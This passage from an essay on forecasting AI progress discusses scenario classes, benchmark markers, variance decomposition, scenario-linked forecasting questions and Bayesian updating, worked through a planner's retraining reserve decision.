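The probabilities of the classes can add up to 100% only if each possible future belongs to exactly one class. The appliedAI Institute says that its projections are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, because one of them will describe events most closely. The Forecasting Research Institute also assigns each future to the scenario that matches it best. It counts a future with even less progress than the slow scenario as slow, so the classes include every future at the low end.

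But someone still has to judge which match is best. The appliedAI Institute names observable signs for each projection, though the evidence on its website already supports different projections.

| Measure | Plateau | Continued Pace | Accelerated Pace | Latest figure on the website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Stays below 50% | No figure | Near human level | 84.6% |
| AI in software work | Productivity up 10–20% | Productivity up 50–70% | AI writes over 90% of code | At Anthropic, productivity up 67% and about 90% of code |
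| Humanoid robots a year | Limited use | Over 50,000 by 2028 | Over 100,000 | 10,000–15,000 in 2025 |

AI systems had passed the Plateau scenario's limit on ARC-AGI-2 before the institute published its study, so nobody can use that sign to recognise a plateau. Anthropic's productivity fits Continued Pace, but its share of AI-written code puts it on the edge of Accelerated Pace. A productivity gain of 35% would fit none of the three scenarios.

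Experts can agree on every fact about 2030 and still choose different classes. Suppose AI can do any freelance software job but robots can barely unload a dishwasher. A programmer might call that rapid progress, while a robotics engineer might call it slow. Karger and colleagues told participants that progress could be uneven and asked them to choose the best match on balance. This lets people answer the question, but two people who both give a class 14% may have different futures in mind.

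A team can avoid the problem by defining the classes with one measure and treating everything else as a forecast within each class. The planner could use the best AI system's 50% time horizon on 31 December 2030. Her forecaster's curve gives a 28% chance of a horizon below 1,000 hours, a 53% chance of 1,000 to 32,000 hours, and a 19% chance of anything longer. She would also have to name the task suite and say what happens if METR stops using it.

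Classes defined by a measure, such as time horizons, depend entirely on that measure. If time horizons turn out to be a poor guide to real work, the classes will be clear but won't matter much to the person using them. A panel's vote is vaguer, but the panel can take account of things nobody thought to measure. One compromise is to define the classes by a measure and ask a panel to vote only if the measure fails.

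### How much spread do markers leave out?

A class also contains many outcomes, and its marker is only one of them. Suppose class $k$ has probability $p_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, and the overall mean is $\mu$. The total variance is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=\sum_k p_k\sigma_k^2+\sum_k p_k(\mu_k-\mu)^2$$

The first sum is the average variance within the classes, and the second is the variance between their means. Someone who has only the probabilities and one marker per class can calculate the second sum but not the first.

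The table applies this to the planner's three classes. It measures distance in doublings, so the averages are on a logarithmic scale.

| Time horizon at the end of 2030 | Probability | Average | Standard deviation within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 hours | 28% | 240 hours | 1.7 doublings |
| 1,000 to 32,000 hours | 53% | 5,300 hours | 1.4 doublings |
| Above 32,000 hours | 19% | 115,000 hours | 1.6 doublings |

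The variance between the averages is about 9.1 and the average variance within the classes is about 2.3, for a total of 11.4. Markers at the three averages would therefore keep 80% of the variance. Their standard deviation would be 3.0 doublings instead of 3.4, which is a fairly small loss. (The marker in her fast story, 32,000 hours, is at the very bottom of the fast class, so it would represent that class badly.)

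Markers work well here because the time horizon defines the classes. They work much less well for consequences such as jobs. The economists' median forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 range from 55.0% to 59.2% across the three scenarios, but their 80% interval for the rapid scenario alone runs from 45.5% to 61.0%, which includes the medians of the other two.

If we treat the medians as means, the variance between the scenarios is about 2.1. An 80% interval of 15.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 points on a bell curve, or a variance of 36.6. The rapid scenario has a probability of 14%, so it adds

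$$0.14\times36.6\approx5.1$$

to the total. That is already more than twice the variance between all three medians. Even if the economists had been certain about participation in the slow and moderate scenarios, the total standard deviation would be 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the bare medians. With standard deviations of 3 and 4 points in those two scenarios, which are invented but modest figures, the total would be 4.3, almost three times what the medians show.

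Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied why experts disagree about the long-run economy. Most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. Their analysis divides the variation between experts' opinions, whereas the calculation above divides uncertainty about the outcome, but both suggest that even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would leave the planner with much of her uncertainty about jobs. She should ask for a range of job losses within each class, and perhaps spend some of her research budget on studying how firms respond to AI.

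### Forecasting questions tied to scenarios

Another way to combine the two forms is to leave the scenarios without probabilities and forecast events on the way to them. Metaculus tried this with the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from AI, at a two-day workshop in 2023. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, based on how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be and whether companies and countries would cooperate. Experts listed developments that could lead to each scenario and ranked them. The organisers then turned roughly the top 20 into forecasting questions, together with policies that might affect them.

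They made vague terms checkable. For instance, an event counted as a "moderate catastrophe" only if it led a head of state or senior minister from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. They also compared two futures with different policies on computer hardware. The median chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% in one future and 68% in the other.

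That comparison could help a government choose a policy, but only five or six people answered the average question, so the median could move a good deal if one or two of them changed their minds. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, later published two scenarios with linked questions on Metaculus. In one, people build powerful AI tools with little ability to act on their own. In the other, technology develops in a decentralised way with an emphasis on defence. The writers chose these futures because people often mention them but rarely describe them in detail. They offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments on the questions, which rewarded good arguments more than accurate forecasts.

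The two scenarios can't serve as classes, because a decentralised world could also rely on AI tools, and many possible futures resemble neither. Readers can still learn from the questions whether particular steps are likely, but a step that would happen in both scenarios doesn't show which one is coming.

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock made this point central to their proposal in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Tetlock's experiments had shown that scenarios can inflate experts' probabilities, and he also co-wrote the survey of economists. The proposal starts with a set of contrasting scenarios for the distant future. For each one, analysts write several short-term questions whose answers would be early signs of it. Forecasters then answer the questions, and policymakers watch which scenario the answers point to.

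Forecasters have a reasonable record over a year or two but almost none over decades, so it makes sense for them to forecast only the near future while the scenario writers decide which near-term events matter. Scoblic and Tetlock wanted each question to distinguish between scenarios, and the questions in each cluster to measure different things.

### Updating the probabilities

When one of these questions is answered, the analyst can use *Bayes' rule* to update the probability of each class. The analyst multiplies each probability by the chance of that answer in that class, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

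Suppose the planner's forecaster asks whether METR will have measured a 50% time horizon of at least 300 hours by the end of 2027. He gives this a 10% chance if the world is heading for the slow class of scenarios, 40% for the middle class and 80% for the fast class. These numbers are invented.

| Class for 2030 | Before | Chance of "yes" | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 hours | 28% | 10% | 7% | 41% |
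| 1,000 to 32,000 hours | 53% | 40% | 54% | 52% |
| Above 32,000 hours | 19% | 80% | 39% | 6% |

If the answer is yes, the probability of the fast class becomes

$$\frac{0.19\times0.8}{0.28\times0.1+0.53\times0.4+0.19\times0.8}=\frac{0.152}{0.392}\approx39\%$$

The small retraining reserve had the lowest expected cost when the probability of the fast class was between 5% and 30%. At 6% the planner should keep the small reserve, but at 39% she should switch to the full one, provided she still has time and the costs haven't changed. The probability of the middle class hardly changes in either case, so someone who watched only the most likely class would think they had learned almost nothing from the answer.

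The denominator, 39%, is the chance of a yes that the forecaster's own numbers imply. This gives him a way to check them before 2027 ends. The range worked out from METR's trend for December 2027, 75 to 770 hours, implies about a 40% chance of at least 300 hours, so the two agree. If a well-calibrated crowd said 70% instead, he would have to change something. Were he to accept the crowd's figure and keep the two right-hand columns of his table, the fast class would have a probability of

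$$0.7\times39\%+0.3\times6\%\approx29\%$$

The planner would then be almost at the point of switching, well before METR had published the result.

Bayes' rule is easy to misuse when combining the answers to several questions. Suppose another laboratory measures the same AI system on similar tasks and also gets a horizon above 300 hours. If the forecaster treats this as independent evidence with the same chances as before, the probability of the fast class rises from 39% to 58%. But a second test of the same system was very likely to agree with the first, so the correct figure is probably not much above 39%. The forecaster would learn more from a different kind of question, such as whether AI companies are using AI to do most of their research.

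The chances in the third column are judgements too, and people can adjust them to suit the result. If the answer is yes, someone who dislikes the fast scenario could say that 300 hours was always likely in the middle class too. A team should therefore publish these chances with the question, before anyone knows the answer.

### False precision, neglected classes and old numbers

Critics can fairly say that 5%, 50% and 45% look more exact than any judgement about AI can be. The appliedAI Institute calls them point estimates for use in decisions and admits substantial uncertainty, but a reader who sees only the chart will miss that. Leaving the numbers out has the drawback Schneider pointed out, so a team would do better to publish a range for each class and show which decisions would change within it. For the planner, the small reserve is best whether the fast class has a 15% or a 25% chance.

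Precise numbers can also lead readers to compare scenarios that are defined differently. The appliedAI Institute gives Accelerated Pace a 45% probability, and economists give the rapid scenario 14%. But the rapid scenario requires AI to surpass people at most tasks, while Accelerated Pace requires much less, so the gap is a poor measure of how much the two groups disagree.

Readers may also plan for the most likely class and forget the rest. The planner would then neglect the fast class, where her losses lie. Which class is most likely depends partly on where authors draw the lines between classes. If they split her middle class at about 5,200 hours, each half has a probability of about 27%, and the slow class becomes the most likely at 28%, although the underlying forecast is the same. Authors can reduce the risk that readers neglect the other classes by listing the possible losses beside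 each probability. The appliedAI Institute does something similar when it tells readers to prepare for both continued and accelerated progress, because it gives a 95% chance that one of the two will occur.

Probabilities also go out of date, sometimes within months. In August 2026 the appliedAI Institute's website still relied on benchmark scores from early in the year and a seven-month doubling time for METR's time horizons. The institute may have reviewed newer evidence and decided that it made no difference, but readers cannot tell from the page.

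The study plans to check the probabilities every quarter, review the evidence within two weeks of certain trigger events, and explain any change of more than five percentage points. These rules are good on paper, but two of the triggers have problems. One is that several laboratories report that AI writes most of their code. The study itself says that leading firms already report this, so it can't prompt a new estimate. Another is a METR horizon above 24 hours, with no success rate given. If the second-hand report about GPT-6 Astra completing a working week's task is right, that has probably happened since the August review.

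The institute's time frame makes its probabilities harder to update. It describes them as covering "the next 36 months", which ran to March 2029 when it published the study and to August 2029 when it last reviewed the website. If the period moves forward with each review, an unchanged 45% refers to a slightly different event each time. If the end date is fixed, five months without a clear acceleration should have lowered the probability a little, unless other evidence raised it. Forecasters who name an end date, such as 31 December 2030, avoid this ambiguity.
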